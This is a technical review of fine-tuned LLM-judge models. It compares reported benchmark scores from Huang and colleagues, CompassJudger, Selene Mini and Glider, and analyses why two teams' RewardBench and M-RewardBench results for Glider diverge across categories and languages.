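But these results don't show that judge training caused the preference, because Huang and colleagues did not run the untuned backbones on LLMBar. Zeng and colleagues had tested several general-purpose models without judge training. Those based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and Falcon also scored below chance on the adversarial pairs, which the team had filtered against ChatGPT. The four judges may have inherited a weakness that most models of 2023 had.

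DeBERTa is a small language model that reads text but does not generate it. A version that Huang and colleagues trained to classify answers got only 37% of the adversarial pairs right, so a model that never learned to write can have much the same bias toward fluent text as the four judges. This complicates the explanation Huang and colleagues suggest for why DeBERTa beat those judges, which is that learning to write fluent text makes a model prefer it.

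The comparison with GPT-4 is also less exact than it looks. GPT-4's five scores are identical to those Zeng and colleagues had published for it with a plain prompt, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's adversarial average from 73% to 81% by adding a few rules to the prompt, such as one to prioritize executing the instruction honestly. (Their averages give each of the four groups equal weight.) A fine-tuned judge would benefit from such rules only if it still followed instructions in the prompt.

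### New criteria and new prompts

Huang and colleagues asked the judges about specific aspects of an answer. HaluEval tests whether a judge can detect invented facts in summaries, dialogue and answers to questions. ToxicChat tests whether it can detect toxic messages. For both, the judge gave a score, and the team searched for the cut-off that best turned scores into yes-or-no verdicts.

| Judge | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, summaries | HaluEval, dialogue | ToxicChat, accuracy | ToxicChat, F1 |
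|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 52.2 |
| Prometheus 7B | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 77.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 | 95.1 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 94.5 | 82.8 |

F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are toxic with the share of toxic messages that the judge catches. On ToxicChat, F1 shows a much larger gap than accuracy does. Prometheus's poor results are surprising, since its developers built it to apply any rubric the user supplies. Auto-J did match GPT-3.5 on the test for invented facts in answers to questions.

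Huang and colleagues then gave Auto-J and Prometheus their original, general prompts instead of prompts adapted to factuality or toxicity. If the judges had been following the adapted prompts, their accuracy should have dropped. It rose in all eight comparisons, by at most four points. Huang and colleagues conclude that both models had lost their general ability to understand instructions. But their table also shows that the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9% on SALAD-Bench, a pairwise safety test, so Auto-J could respond to a change of criterion in at least one setting.

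The study also tested two standard ways of improving a prompt. The first was to ask for reasoning before the verdict. JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in their usual format, and their accuracy changed by less than a point. GPT-3.5 gained three points on JudgeLM's test and six on PandaLM's. This difference is the study's clearest evidence that fine-tuning had made the judges' behaviour inflexible.

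The second method, adding a few worked examples to the prompt, provides weaker evidence. JudgeLM fell from 68% to 41% on PandaLM's test, while PandaLM barely changed. But GPT-4 also fell on that test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so judge training can't explain all of the harm to JudgeLM. GPT-4's drop also contradicts the paper's statement that both methods greatly improved the closed models.

### Three kinds of model, one set of labels

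Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories and is of little use for anything else. To test this, they trained three kinds of model on each of the four judges' data sets:

- Vicuna 7B, which writes out its verdict as text, as the original judges do.
- The same Vicuna 7B with a classification head, a new final layer that outputs the verdict directly as a label or a number.
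- DeBERTa, also with a classification head, which is about 20 times smaller than Vicuna 7B.

| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

Neither the ability to generate text nor the larger size made much difference on three of the four tests. On the fourth, Auto-J's, DeBERTa trailed by 15 points. The authors suggest this is because many of the inputs exceed the 512 tokens that DeBERTa can read.

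The models also agreed more with each other than with GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 score was 83 to 85 between any two of them and 64 to 65 between each of them and GPT-4. On the Prometheus test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

Models trained on the same labels would agree with each other even if all of them graded well, so this agreement proves little by itself. On the Prometheus test, each model's scores correlate with the labels at about 0.83. If the models differed from the labels in unrelated ways, any two would correlate with each other at roughly 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.69. The actual correlation is at least 0.95, so they differ from the labels in nearly the same way.

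The three models seem to have picked up common quirks from the training data, as Huang and colleagues argue. If the labels were noisy and the models had learned to ignore the noise, GPT-4's scores should match the models' scores better than they match the labels. Instead, they correlate at 0.63 with the models' scores and 0.74 with the labels. If what the models share beyond the labels had nothing to do with GPT-4's assessment, the expected correlation between GPT-4 and the models would be about 0.74 × 0.83, or 0.61, close to the observed 0.63.

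The experiment therefore supports the claim that a high score on an in-domain test doesn't show that a judge reasons about the answers, since a small classifier can get the same score. It doesn't show that the three kinds of model behave alike on other tests, and DeBERTa did somewhat better than the released judges on LLMBar. It also doesn't show that judge training always has this effect, because each of these judges learned only one or two tasks from a fairly uniform data set, on a backbone from 2023. Huang and colleagues did not reject such judges, but proposed passing the doubtful cases to GPT-4.

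### Judges with broader training

In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) accept much of this diagnosis. They argue that judges become rigid because most judging data uses a uniform output format. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for an explanation and one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse", but Skywork-Critic 8B, a specialised judge, replies with only the letter A in brackets.

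To remedy this, CompassJudger-1 was trained on a mix of many datasets, including the training sets of JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J. Qwen2.5-72B regraded the older examples. The final mixture has about 900,000 entries. One fifth are written critiques, three fifths are reward data (pairs labelled with a winner), and one fifth are general instructions unrelated to judging.

An experiment with these proportions shows that the harm from narrow training can go unnoticed on RewardBench. As the share of reward data rose from 66% to 83%, the 7B judge's RewardBench score stayed at 83%. But its score fell from 70% to 44% on JudgerBench, the team's own test, which also requires critiques and particular output formats. Leaving out the general instructions hardly changed the judging scores, so variety in the judging tasks seems to matter most.

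Hard pairs remained difficult after broad training. CompassJudger-1 7B scored 90% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, compared with 80% for its untuned backbone, Qwen2.5-7B. On Chat Hard, it scored 61% to the backbone's 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Atla Selene Mini*, a report by the judge's developer, gives a stronger result. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8B judge trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public data sets, covering scoring, pairwise comparison and classification. For each example, a model wrote one critique arguing for the right verdict and one arguing for a wrong verdict, and training made the first more likely and the second less likely. The report compares the judge with its untuned backbone, the control that is missing from the study by Huang and colleagues:

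| Test | Auto-J 13B | Untuned Llama-3.1-8B | Selene Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (correlation) | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.746 |
| FLASK (correlation) | 0.350 | 0.448 | 0.613 |
| RewardBench (%) | 64.0 | 75.0 | 89.1 |
| EvalBiasBench (%) | 42.5 | 65.0 | 86.3 |
| LFQA (%) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 68.8 |

EvalBiasBench tests judges for known biases, so it is the closest benchmark here to LLMBar. Auto-J again scores below 50%, and judge training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21 points. Training improved scores on ten of the eleven benchmarks in the report. The exception is LFQA, which compares long answers to questions. Even Auto-J did better there. Selene Mini also kept its lead over its backbone on RewardBench when the developers changed the prompt's layout, for instance to JSON. This shows that it is robust to formatting changes, but the criteria stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether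 it would follow a new criterion.

In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed the criterion by adding a sentence to the prompt that told the judge to prefer the more detailed answer if both were correct and complete. This should rarely matter in Chat Hard, where one answer is supposed to be wrong. But RISE 32B, a more specialised judge, lost 10.7 points there, while CompassJudger-2's score changed less. Unlike Auto-J and Prometheus, which had mostly failed to react to new instructions, RISE reacted to one where it should rarely have applied.

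RISE also shows how hard it is to tell whether judge training destroys general ability. Its developers found in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) that the 32B judge matched Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on general benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM. Zhang and colleagues tested it on IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and it scored 63%, compared with 80% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both results can be right, because the developers' benchmarks included no comparable test. But RISE was trained from the base version of Qwen2.5, which had not had chat training, so it may never have had the ability it appears to have lost. CompassJudger-2 32B scored 79% on IFEval, almost the same as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

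### Tests by other teams

The advantage that developers report over untuned models can depend heavily on the evaluation setup. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, Zhang and colleagues report 23% accuracy for untuned Qwen2.5-7B and 63% for CompassJudger-2 7B. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 58% and 63% for the same two models. *JudgePanel* still found that CompassJudger-2 beat the untuned model on all four of its benchmarks, but concluded that specialised judges in general do not consistently beat general-purpose models.

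Judge training can also make verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves. M-Prometheus 3B scored 0.245 on the paper's main measure of inconsistency, compared with 0.530 for untuned Qwen2.5-3B. A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most controlled follow-up to Huang and colleagues. The team trained three newer backbones, of 8 to 24 billion parameters, to tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Some judges were trained on solutions from older, weaker models and others on solutions from newer, stronger ones. All the judges trained on weak models' solutions did worse on strong models' solutions. Part of that drop could be because stronger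 models make subtler mistakes. But when both kinds of judge were tested on the same strong models' solutions, those trained on such solutions did better in every case, by up to 7.6 points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems absent from their training data. Newer judges can still overfit, but these losses are far smaller than the collapse of the first Prometheus on pairs.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025) also challenge the idea that writing adds nothing to judging. In *Think-J*, they trained a judge to reason before its verdict and found that it beat classifier-based judges. Hui Huang and Hongli Zhou co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 study.

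Finally, a judge's accuracy can vary by task even in models that were not trained to judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 such models as judges on eight benchmarks. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, agreed with the correct verdicts almost 90% of the time, and the much smaller Phi-4-mini reached 88%. But the gap between accuracy on mathematics and on general tasks ranged from under 10 points in some model families to nearly 40 in others. When a fine-tuned judge's accuracy varies across tasks, the variation may therefore come partly from the model it was fine-tuned from.

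## Glider: two teams, two sets of scores

A judge's scores also depend on who runs the test. Glider, a judge with 3.8 billion parameters from the company Patronus AI, came out in December 2024 with a reported average of 78.4% on RewardBench. Four months later, Pombal and colleagues tested it for comparison with M-Prometheus and reported 68.3%. The two teams also disagree on whether Glider does better or worse than chance on the Chat Hard pairs.

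### How Patronus built the judge

Deshpande and colleagues wanted a judge that would accept any text and any criterion. They listed 685 subject areas, from cryptography to veterinary medicine, and 183 criteria, such as fluency and completeness. For each training example, a script picked a subject, a criterion, a length, a scale (0–1, 1–3 or 1–5) and a score. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a rubric, a text to grade, and reasoning that led to the chosen score. As with Prometheus, the score was chosen before the text was written. Llama also produced a wrong score for each example, backed by coherent but mistaken reasoning.

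The script combined user inputs, model outputs, background documents and reference answers under random names, and any of them could be the text to grade. For pairwise examples, Llama wrote two outputs that differed on the criterion, with a rubric that defined 0 and 1. The published prompts include no request for a polished answer to the wrong instruction, the kind of wrong answer found in about half of Chat Hard.

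Llama then checked and corrected its own examples, and the team removed 18,258 of them (14.6%) for faults such as duplication or scores that were not whole numbers, leaving about 107,000. For each remaining example, Llama listed the words and phrases that most influenced the score. The team also added 11,200 examples from eight existing data sets. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the training examples and judged the score to be the most appropriate in 87% of cases, so roughly one label in eight is doubtful.

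Training had two stages and took about five hours on eight GPUs. The first was a single pass of fine-tuning, kept short so that the Phi-3.5-mini backbone would forget as little as possible. The second used the right and wrong outputs together. Each update moves the model's weights in this direction:

β[δ(r_w)·∇log π(y_w|x) − δ(r_l)·∇log π(y_l|x)] + α·∇log π(y_w|x)

Here x is the grading prompt, y_w is the right output and y_l is the wrong one. ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that most increases the probability of output y. The first term makes the right output more likely, the second makes the wrong one less likely, and the third repeats ordinary fine-tuning on the right output. The factors δ depend on how far training has shifted each output's probability, and β = 0.1 and α = 1 set the balance between the terms. The team chose this method, called APO-zero, because it tolerates noisy labels.

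### What the highlights add

Glider writes its reasoning as bullet points, then lists the highlighted phrases, and only then gives a score. To find out whether the highlights help, Deshpande and colleagues trained a second version without them. These are the correlations with the reference scores in direct assessment:

| Test | Glider without highlights | Glider | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
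| BigGen Bench | 0.490 | 0.604 | 0.580 |
| FLASK | 0.570 | 0.615 | 0.572 |
| Feedback Bench | 0.759 | 0.774 | 0.792 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.367 | 0.398 | 0.391 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.418 | 0.522 | 0.497 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.433 | 0.462 | 0.527 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| Average | 0.480 | 0.534 | 0.536 |

The version with highlights scored higher on every test, and its average nearly matched that of Llama-3.1-70B, the much larger model that generated most of its training data. The authors suggest that highlighting phrases makes the judge focus on the relevant parts of the text before it gives a score.

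The benefit mostly disappears when Glider compares pairs of answers. The RewardBench average rose only from 77.8% to 78.4%, and the Reasoning score fell from 90.4% to 88.8%. The exception is LiveBench, which tests whether answers obey several explicit rules at once. The score there rose from 54.2% to 65.4%. The paper gives margins for Glider's scores but doesn't explain what they measure, so it is unclear how much the results would change if the team trained both versions again. Highlights are also not always reliable explanations, since Deshpande and colleagues warn that Glider sometimes highlights words in the prompt instead of the answer.

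### What the 91% human agreement measures

Patronus advertised Glider as having 91.3% agreement with human judgment. This figure is the average of three approval rates from a study in which three annotators reviewed Glider's outputs for 100 examples from the test sets. They approved the reasoning in 91.8% of cases, the highlights in 90.5% and the score in 91.7%.

The annotators reviewed Glider's grades instead of giving their own, and a reader who sees a 4 with sensible reasons may accept it even if they would have given a 3. When people scored the answers independently, as in SummEval, Glider's scores correlated with theirs at between 0.37 and 0.52. The approval study also included no other judge, so we can't tell whether 91% is unusually high. With 100 examples, the 95% margin of error on the score approval is about five points. The paper calls the annotators experts, but it defines an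 expert as anyone who is fluent in English, is over 18, and has either a bachelor's degree or 25 completed annotations.

### The two English profiles

Deshpande and colleagues label their RewardBench results as F1 scores, while Pombal and colleagues report accuracy.

| Category | Pairs | Glider's developers | M-Prometheus team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 87.6 | 81.6 | 6.0 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 14.6 |
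| Safety | 740 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 17.2 |
| Average of the four | | 78.4 | 68.3 | 10.1 |

The M-Prometheus paper reverses the last two scores, with 77.0 under Reasoning and 71.6 under Safety. Its headings are almost certainly swapped, because the scores under Reasoning correspond to whole or half numbers of correct answers out of 740, the number of Safety pairs. The same swap affects its scores for Prometheus 2.

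On Chat Hard, the developers' score of 57.5% is above the range consistent with guessing (45.4% to 54.6%), and the other team's 42.9% is below it. The developers report an average of 69.3% for untuned Phi-3.5-mini. One team's total for Glider is above that average and the other's is below it, so the two totals lead to opposite conclusions about whether judge training helped.

### The gap in other languages

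On M-RewardBench, Glider averages 77.7% in its developers' paper and 70.5% in the M-Prometheus paper. The developers' paper leaves out three of the 23 languages (Persian, Portuguese and one of the two Chinese scripts), but this doesn't explain the gap, because the M-Prometheus average is 70.5% with or without them.

The developers give one score per language, while Pombal and colleagues give one per category, so comparing them requires combining the categories, weighted by size. In Hindi, Glider earned 176.5 points on Chat, 197 on Chat Hard, 761 on Reasoning and 368 on Safety, for a total of 1,502.5 out of 2,869, or 52.4%. The same calculation for all 23 languages reproduces the published average, which confirms the method.

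| Language | Glider's developers | M-Prometheus team, pooled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 70.8 | 52.4 | 18.4 |
| Korean | 81.9 | 67.0 | 14.9 |
| Hebrew | 79.2 | 66.3 | 12.9 |
| French | 83.0 | 77.4 | 5.6 |
| Spanish | 79.1 | 77.7 | 1.4 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 69.5 | 1.3 |
| Greek | 62.6 | 61.8 | 0.8 |

Different averaging can't fully explain the gap in Hindi. Glider's best category there is Chat, at 59.6%, so no weighting of the four categories could reach 70.8%. The alphabet doesn't explain the pattern either, because the teams nearly agree on Greek and Russian but differ by ten points on Ukrainian.

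The developers' multilingual table also contains copying errors. The average in its GPT-4o row is GPT-4 Turbo's average from the paper by Gureja and colleagues. From French to Polish, each GPT-4o score is the one listed for the preceding language in that paper. For example, French has Persian's score and Hindi has Hebrew's. The same shift could in principle have affected Glider's row, but correcting it would move the two teams' results slightly further apart.

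### Possible causes

The two teams' scores for GPT-4o are close. Both papers name the November 2024 version, and their RewardBench averages for it are 85.0% and 86.0%, with no category more than three points apart. Pombal and colleagues' average for Prometheus 2 8x7B is also within about a point of the one Lambert and colleagues published. The difference in Glider's scores therefore seems to come from how one or both teams ran it.

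The difference between F1 and accuracy can't fully explain the gap between the two Hindi scores. A judge that gets a fraction p of the pairs right can have an F1 score of at most 2p/(1 + p), and it reaches that limit only if the right answer is in the same position in every pair it gets right. For Hindi, an accuracy of 52.4% limits F1 to 68.7%, which is below the developers' 70.8%. It would also be strange for the metric to raise the Hindi score by 18 points and the Greek score by less than one. The developers' figures may not even be F1 scores. Their RewardBench row for Prometheus 2 8x7B exactly matches the accuracies from Lambert and colleagues, and their M-RewardBench row for Llama-3.1-70B exactly matches those from Gureja and colleagues.

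RewardBench gives mathematics and code equal weight in the Reasoning score, although there are more than twice as many code pairs. Pombal and colleagues seem to have followed this rule, since their Reasoning scores don't correspond to whole or half numbers of correct answers out of 1,431. If Glider's developers simply counted correct pairs, their method would give a higher score to a judge that is better at code than at mathematics. But even if Glider got every code pair right, a score of 71.6% with equal weighting would rise only to 82.3% when counting pairs, still below the 88.8% its developers reported.

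Several M-Prometheus counts include half points, such as 195.5 out of 456 for Glider on Chat Hard. The code apparently gave half credit when it could not identify a winner. Half credit pulls a score toward 50% but can't push it below 50%, so it doesn't explain a fall from 57.5% to 42.9%. If unreadable outputs had earned no credit, a quarter of all outputs would have to be unreadable to produce that fall. The same rate would have lowered the Chat score to about 65%, but it was 81.6%.

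Half credit is a more plausible cause in Hindi. Glider's Safety score there is exactly 368 out of 736, which is what the code would give if it could not read any of the verdicts. Nearly nine in ten outputs would have to be unreadable to bring the overall score down from 70.8% to 52.4%. But the model would get similar scores by guessing, and neither paper reports how many outputs its code failed to read.

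Glider's prompt has spaces for a pass criterion and a rubric, but RewardBench supplies neither. Each team had to write its own, and neither paper includes them. Deshpande and colleagues show that the wording matters. In one of their examples, the criterion prohibits misinformation, and the text is a question in Turkish about whether a medicine is given to children under 11. Glider treated the question as an unsupported medical claim because the criterion didn't cover texts that make no claim. Deshpande and colleagues advise users to study such failures and add detail to the criterion, since they consider too much detail always better than too little. If they followed this advice on RewardBench and Pombal and colleagues used a generic rubric, Deshpande and colleagues' scores would be higher.

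The format of the comparison could matter too. Malik and colleagues prompted language models on RewardBench 2 in two ways, asking for either ratings or rankings. Glider could be run either way, by scoring each answer separately or by giving a 0 or 1 to the pair. Pombal and colleagues say only that Glider needed "minor code changes", which they promised to release on publication. One necessary change would be to translate Glider's 0 or 1 into a choice between answers A and B.

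The prompt and the code changes are the best of these explanations, because they could affect Glider without affecting GPT-4o. But such differences can also affect general-purpose models, as the JudgeBench scores of 23% and 58% for untuned Qwen2.5-7B showed.

The English scores in the M-Prometheus paper also look odd next to its results in other languages. In that paper, Glider's Reasoning score is 88.0% in French and 88.4% in Spanish, but only 71.6% in English. The developers' English score for Reasoning was close to the French and Spanish figures. It is hard to see why a judge trained in English would be so much better at spotting faulty code and mathematics when the prompts are in French. Unequal weighting explains part of the difference, but adjusting for it would raise the English score to 82.3% at most. Something probably went wrong for Glider in the English run, so 68.3% may be too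 low. The developers' 78.4% isn't necessarily right either, since they had a product to promote and chose the rubric themselves.

No third team seems to have published Glider's category scores on RewardBench. A useful rerun would try several rubrics on the same pairs, save every output, and report ties and unreadable verdicts separately. Until someone does this, the ten-point gap is a reason not to rank Glider against judges that score less than ten points above or below it.

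The developers may have little reason to settle the question now. According to Patronus AI's documentation site, which gives no retirement date, the company has retired both Glider and its evaluation platform and now develops training data and simulated environments for other AI models.

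## Glider and Prometheus 2 in 23 languages

In April 2025, Pombal and colleagues published each judge's accuracy on M-RewardBench by category and language. They tested every judge on the same translated pairs, so their tables are the best available for comparing languages, although Glider's developers report higher totals for some languages. This table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the 23 languages. For Prometheus 2 and GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, it includes only the most informative categories.

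| Language | Glider, Chat | Glider, Chat Hard | Glider, Reasoning | Glider, Safety | Prometheus 2 7B, Chat | Prometheus 2 7B, Reasoning | Prometheus 2 8x7B, Chat Hard | GPT-4o, Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 67.6 | 49.9 | 88.0 | 76.2 | 83.8 | 68.9 | 44.8 | 97.3 |
| Spanish | 65.9 | 51.4 | 88.4 | 76.0 | 88.2 | 71.5 | 45.0 | 95.6 |
| Turkish | 62.5 | 44.3 | 83.7 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 69.4 | 39.7 | 92.9 |
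| Hebrew | 53.9 | 49.1 | 78.3 | 57.3 | 63.9 | 68.7 | 36.7 | 94.9 |
| Indonesian | 69.3 | 50.9 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 79.1 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 95.6 |
| Greek | 57.8 | 45.8 | 72.6 | 51.4 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 39.9 | 95.3 |
| Hindi | 59.6 | 48.4 | 53.2 | 50.0 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 39.4 | 95.6 |

### What each judge loses

In French, Glider is right on nearly nine in ten Reasoning pairs and three in four Safety pairs. In Hindi it is close to chance in all four categories, though Hindi is also where the total reported by its developers differs most from the one here. Turkish falls in between, with a Reasoning score almost as high as in French but a Safety score no better than guessing.

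Prometheus 2 7B loses accuracy in a different category, Chat, where its score drops from 88% in Spanish to 64% in Hebrew. Its Reasoning score stays between 68% and 73% in all 23 languages, so a developer who tested it only on Reasoning would conclude that it grades Hebrew about as well as Spanish.

The 8x7B model does much better on Chat, where its lowest score is 84%, in Turkish. On Chat Hard it averages 41% across the translated languages. Its best result there, 45.09% in German, is just below the range consistent with guessing, which starts at 45.14%, so in every translated language it picks the wrong answer more often than guessing would explain. In English the same judge scored about 47%, which is consistent with guessing.

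In Hebrew, the smaller Prometheus 2 model beats the larger one on Chat Hard by 12 points, probably because its choices are closer to random rather than because it grades better. Its Chat score in Hebrew is also much closer to 50% than the larger model's. A judge that can barely tell two Hebrew answers apart will score close to 50% on both categories, which lowers its Chat score and raises its Chat Hard score. The larger model seems to read Hebrew well enough to recognize the more polished answer, but polish is a misleading cue on Chat Hard.

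### Which gaps are larger than chance

Even if a judge were equally accurate in all 23 languages and its errors were independent, its best and worst scores would differ by a little under four standard errors on average. The next table gives the actual spread between each judge's best and worst language, in points, with the spread expected from chance in brackets.

| Category | Glider | Prometheus 2 7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B | GPT-4o |
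|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 17 (11) | 24 (9) | 10 (7) | 4 (5) |
| Chat Hard | 12 (10) | 7 (10) | 8 (9) | 10 (9) |
| Reasoning | 35 (4) | 5 (5) | 6 (4) | 3 (3) |
| Safety | 29 (7) | 18 (7) | 10 (6) | 4 (5) |

The bracketed figures mostly tend to overestimate the chance spread, because every language uses the same pairs and a pair that is hard in Czech is usually hard in Polish too. Reasoning is the exception, because each of its code problems appears in six programming languages, which could roughly double the chance spread there.

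Glider's scores on Reasoning and Safety vary across languages far more than chance would explain, as do Prometheus 2 7B's scores on Chat and Safety. The 8x7B model has smaller gaps between languages in the same two categories. On Chat Hard, language makes little difference to any of the four judges' scores, and GPT-4o's scores in the other categories vary no more than expected by chance.

A safe rule when comparing two languages is to ignore differences of less than about 7 points on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, or about 5 on Safety. Glider's Chat scores in French and Spanish are therefore indistinguishable, but the 14-point gap between French and Hebrew is real.

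### The languages the backbone knows

Glider was trained as a judge only on English examples, so any ability it has in other languages comes from its backbone, Phi-3.5-mini. Microsoft's model card for Phi-3.5-mini, reproduced on NVIDIA's *phi 3 5 mini* page, lists 23 supported languages. M-RewardBench also covers 23 languages, including Hindi, Greek, Persian, Romanian, Indonesian and Vietnamese, which are not on the card.

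Glider does worse in the six unsupported languages than in the supported ones. It averages 74% compared with 84% on Reasoning, and 56% compared with 68% on Safety. The difference is only 3 points on Chat, and there is almost none on Chat Hard.

Comparing Glider with Prometheus 2 7B helps show whether these six languages are harder for any small model, because Prometheus's backbone is Mistral 7B and Microsoft's list should have no bearing on it. Its Reasoning score is only 1 point lower in the six languages, so Glider's 10-point gap (6 points without the doubtful Hindi result) seems to come from Phi. But on Chat, Prometheus 2 7B scores 7 points lower in these languages, a bigger drop than Glider's. To some extent, then, these are just languages that small models in general handle less well.

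It also has clear exceptions. Turkish is listed on the card, yet Glider's Safety score is lowest in that language. Hebrew, Arabic and Korean are listed too, but Glider's Chat scores in those languages are only 54% to 55%. Indonesian isn't listed, yet Glider's Chat score there is its third best.

Phi-3.5-mini's ability evidently varies widely among its supported languages. According to a copy of its model card on Hugging Face, it scores 44% in Arabic, 53% in Chinese, 58% in Dutch, 61% in French and 62% in German on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Glider's Reasoning scores put these languages in the same order, except that French and German are swapped. Five languages are too few to prove much, and Pombal and colleagues did not run untuned Phi-3.5-mini, which would have been the direct test.

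In 2024, Gureja and colleagues ran Mistral 7B v0.2, the untuned backbone of Prometheus 2 7B, on M-RewardBench. Its five weakest languages were Hebrew, Hindi, Greek, Persian and Arabic, the same five in which Prometheus 2 7B has its lowest Chat scores. Excluding Chinese, which Gureja and colleagues report as one language, the backbone's total scores and the judge's Chat scores correlate at about 0.93. English judge training seems to have left the backbone's ranking of languages almost unchanged.

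Changing the backbone changes the ranking. Pombal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same English judging data, so that data can't explain the differences in their scores. On Chat in Hindi, the Mistral version scored 58% and the Qwen version scored 80%. In Hebrew, the scores were 69% and 88%.

### Script and the amount of text

Prometheus 2 7B is weak in five languages, which are written in the Hebrew, Devanagari, Greek and Arabic scripts. Its Chat score is at most 70% in all five, and at least 77% in all 12 languages that use the Latin alphabet. One possible reason is the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokeniser built mostly from English text often splits words in other scripts into single letters or smaller pieces, so the model has to derive the meaning from many more tokens.

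Neither benchmark paper measures the effect of tokenization, but comparing the two Prometheus 2 models gives a rough test because their backbones share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The 7B model's Chat score is 17 points lower in the five languages than in the Latin-alphabet ones, while the 8x7B model's is 4 points lower. Awkward tokenization alone therefore can't explain the lower scores, although a larger model may cope with it better.

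Glider's scores don't divide so cleanly. Its lowest Chat score is in Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, and its Safety scores in Turkish and Spanish are 27 points apart. M-RewardBench has the same pairs in simplified and traditional Chinese, yet Glider's Reasoning score is 85% in simplified and 74% in traditional, while its Chat score is 8 points higher in traditional. The Chat difference is at the edge of sampling error, but the Reasoning difference is too large to explain that way. Each Prometheus 2 model's Reasoning scores in the two scripts are within a point of each other, so the drop in traditional characters seems specific to Glider.

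Gureja and colleagues also grouped languages by script, by family and by how much data exists for them. Average scores across all the models they tested ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script scored higher, as did languages with more data. These groupings overlap so much that it is hard to attribute the differences to any one of them. The family comparison rests on especially little evidence, since Turkish is the only Turkic language in the benchmark and Chinese the only Sino-Tibetan one. The Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families scored highest, but Prometheus 2 7B is weak in Greek, Hindi and Persian, which are all Indo-European.

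The amount of data is the most plausible of the three explanations, but the measure used for it is crude. It comes from a 2020 classification that puts Hindi and Persian in a higher class than Indonesian and Romanian, yet Prometheus 2 7B does much better on Chat in Indonesian (79%) and Romanian (84%) than in Hindi (65%) and Persian (68%). The classification doesn't measure how much of each language was in the backbone's own training data, which is what should matter.

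### Code that needs no translation

A simpler explanation for Prometheus 2 7B's flat Reasoning scores across languages is that more than two thirds of the Reasoning pairs are computer code. A translator can change the task description and the comments, but a bug in a Java function stays much the same in the Hebrew and Spanish versions of the test. A judge could therefore keep most of its score without understanding much of the surrounding language.

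This also explains how Glider can score 84% on Reasoning and 49% on Safety in Turkish, but it doesn't explain Glider's low Reasoning scores in other languages. Glider gets about 226 more Reasoning pairs right in Spanish than in Greek. If language had no effect on the code pairs, that whole difference would have to come from the roughly 447 mathematics pairs, and Glider would have to lose about half of those in Greek. In Hindi, Glider gets about 500 fewer pairs right than in Spanish, which is more than the number of mathematics pairs in the test. It must therefore be losing code pairs too, either because the Hindi task description confuses it or because the scoring program couldn't read its verdicts.

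The judges look much weaker on MM-Eval's Reasoning pairs, which contain school mathematics and no code. In Pombal and colleagues' run, Prometheus 2 7B's scores were consistent with guessing in eight of 11 languages, including English, French and Spanish. Glider scored between 57% and 68%. In French it got 68%, compared with 88% on M-RewardBench. The tests also differ in who wrote the solutions, since one model wrote both in MM-Eval. Even so, a high Reasoning score on M-RewardBench is poor evidence that a judge can check mathematics in French.

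The 7B model's exact accuracy on this test is uncertain because Son and colleagues reported an average of 65%, while Pombal and colleagues' scores average 55%.

### How much translation errors could explain

GPT-4o scores 95.6% on Chat in both Hindi and Spanish, so the Hindi pairs produced by Google Translate still contain the information a judge needs. Translation errors may still affect weaker models, which can be misled by a clumsy sentence that a strong model understands. But replacing Google Translate with a worse system lowered the scores of the models Gureja and colleagues tested by only 1 to 3 points, and the largest gaps for Glider and Prometheus 2 7B are many times larger.

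Translation errors could matter more in Chat Hard, where the answers often differ only in a detail. GPT-4o scores 73% on this category in English and averages 66% over the 23 languages. The English test has about 50 more pairs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Gureja and colleagues found that an earlier version of GPT-4o dropped 6 points and that their ten best models dropped about the same on average.

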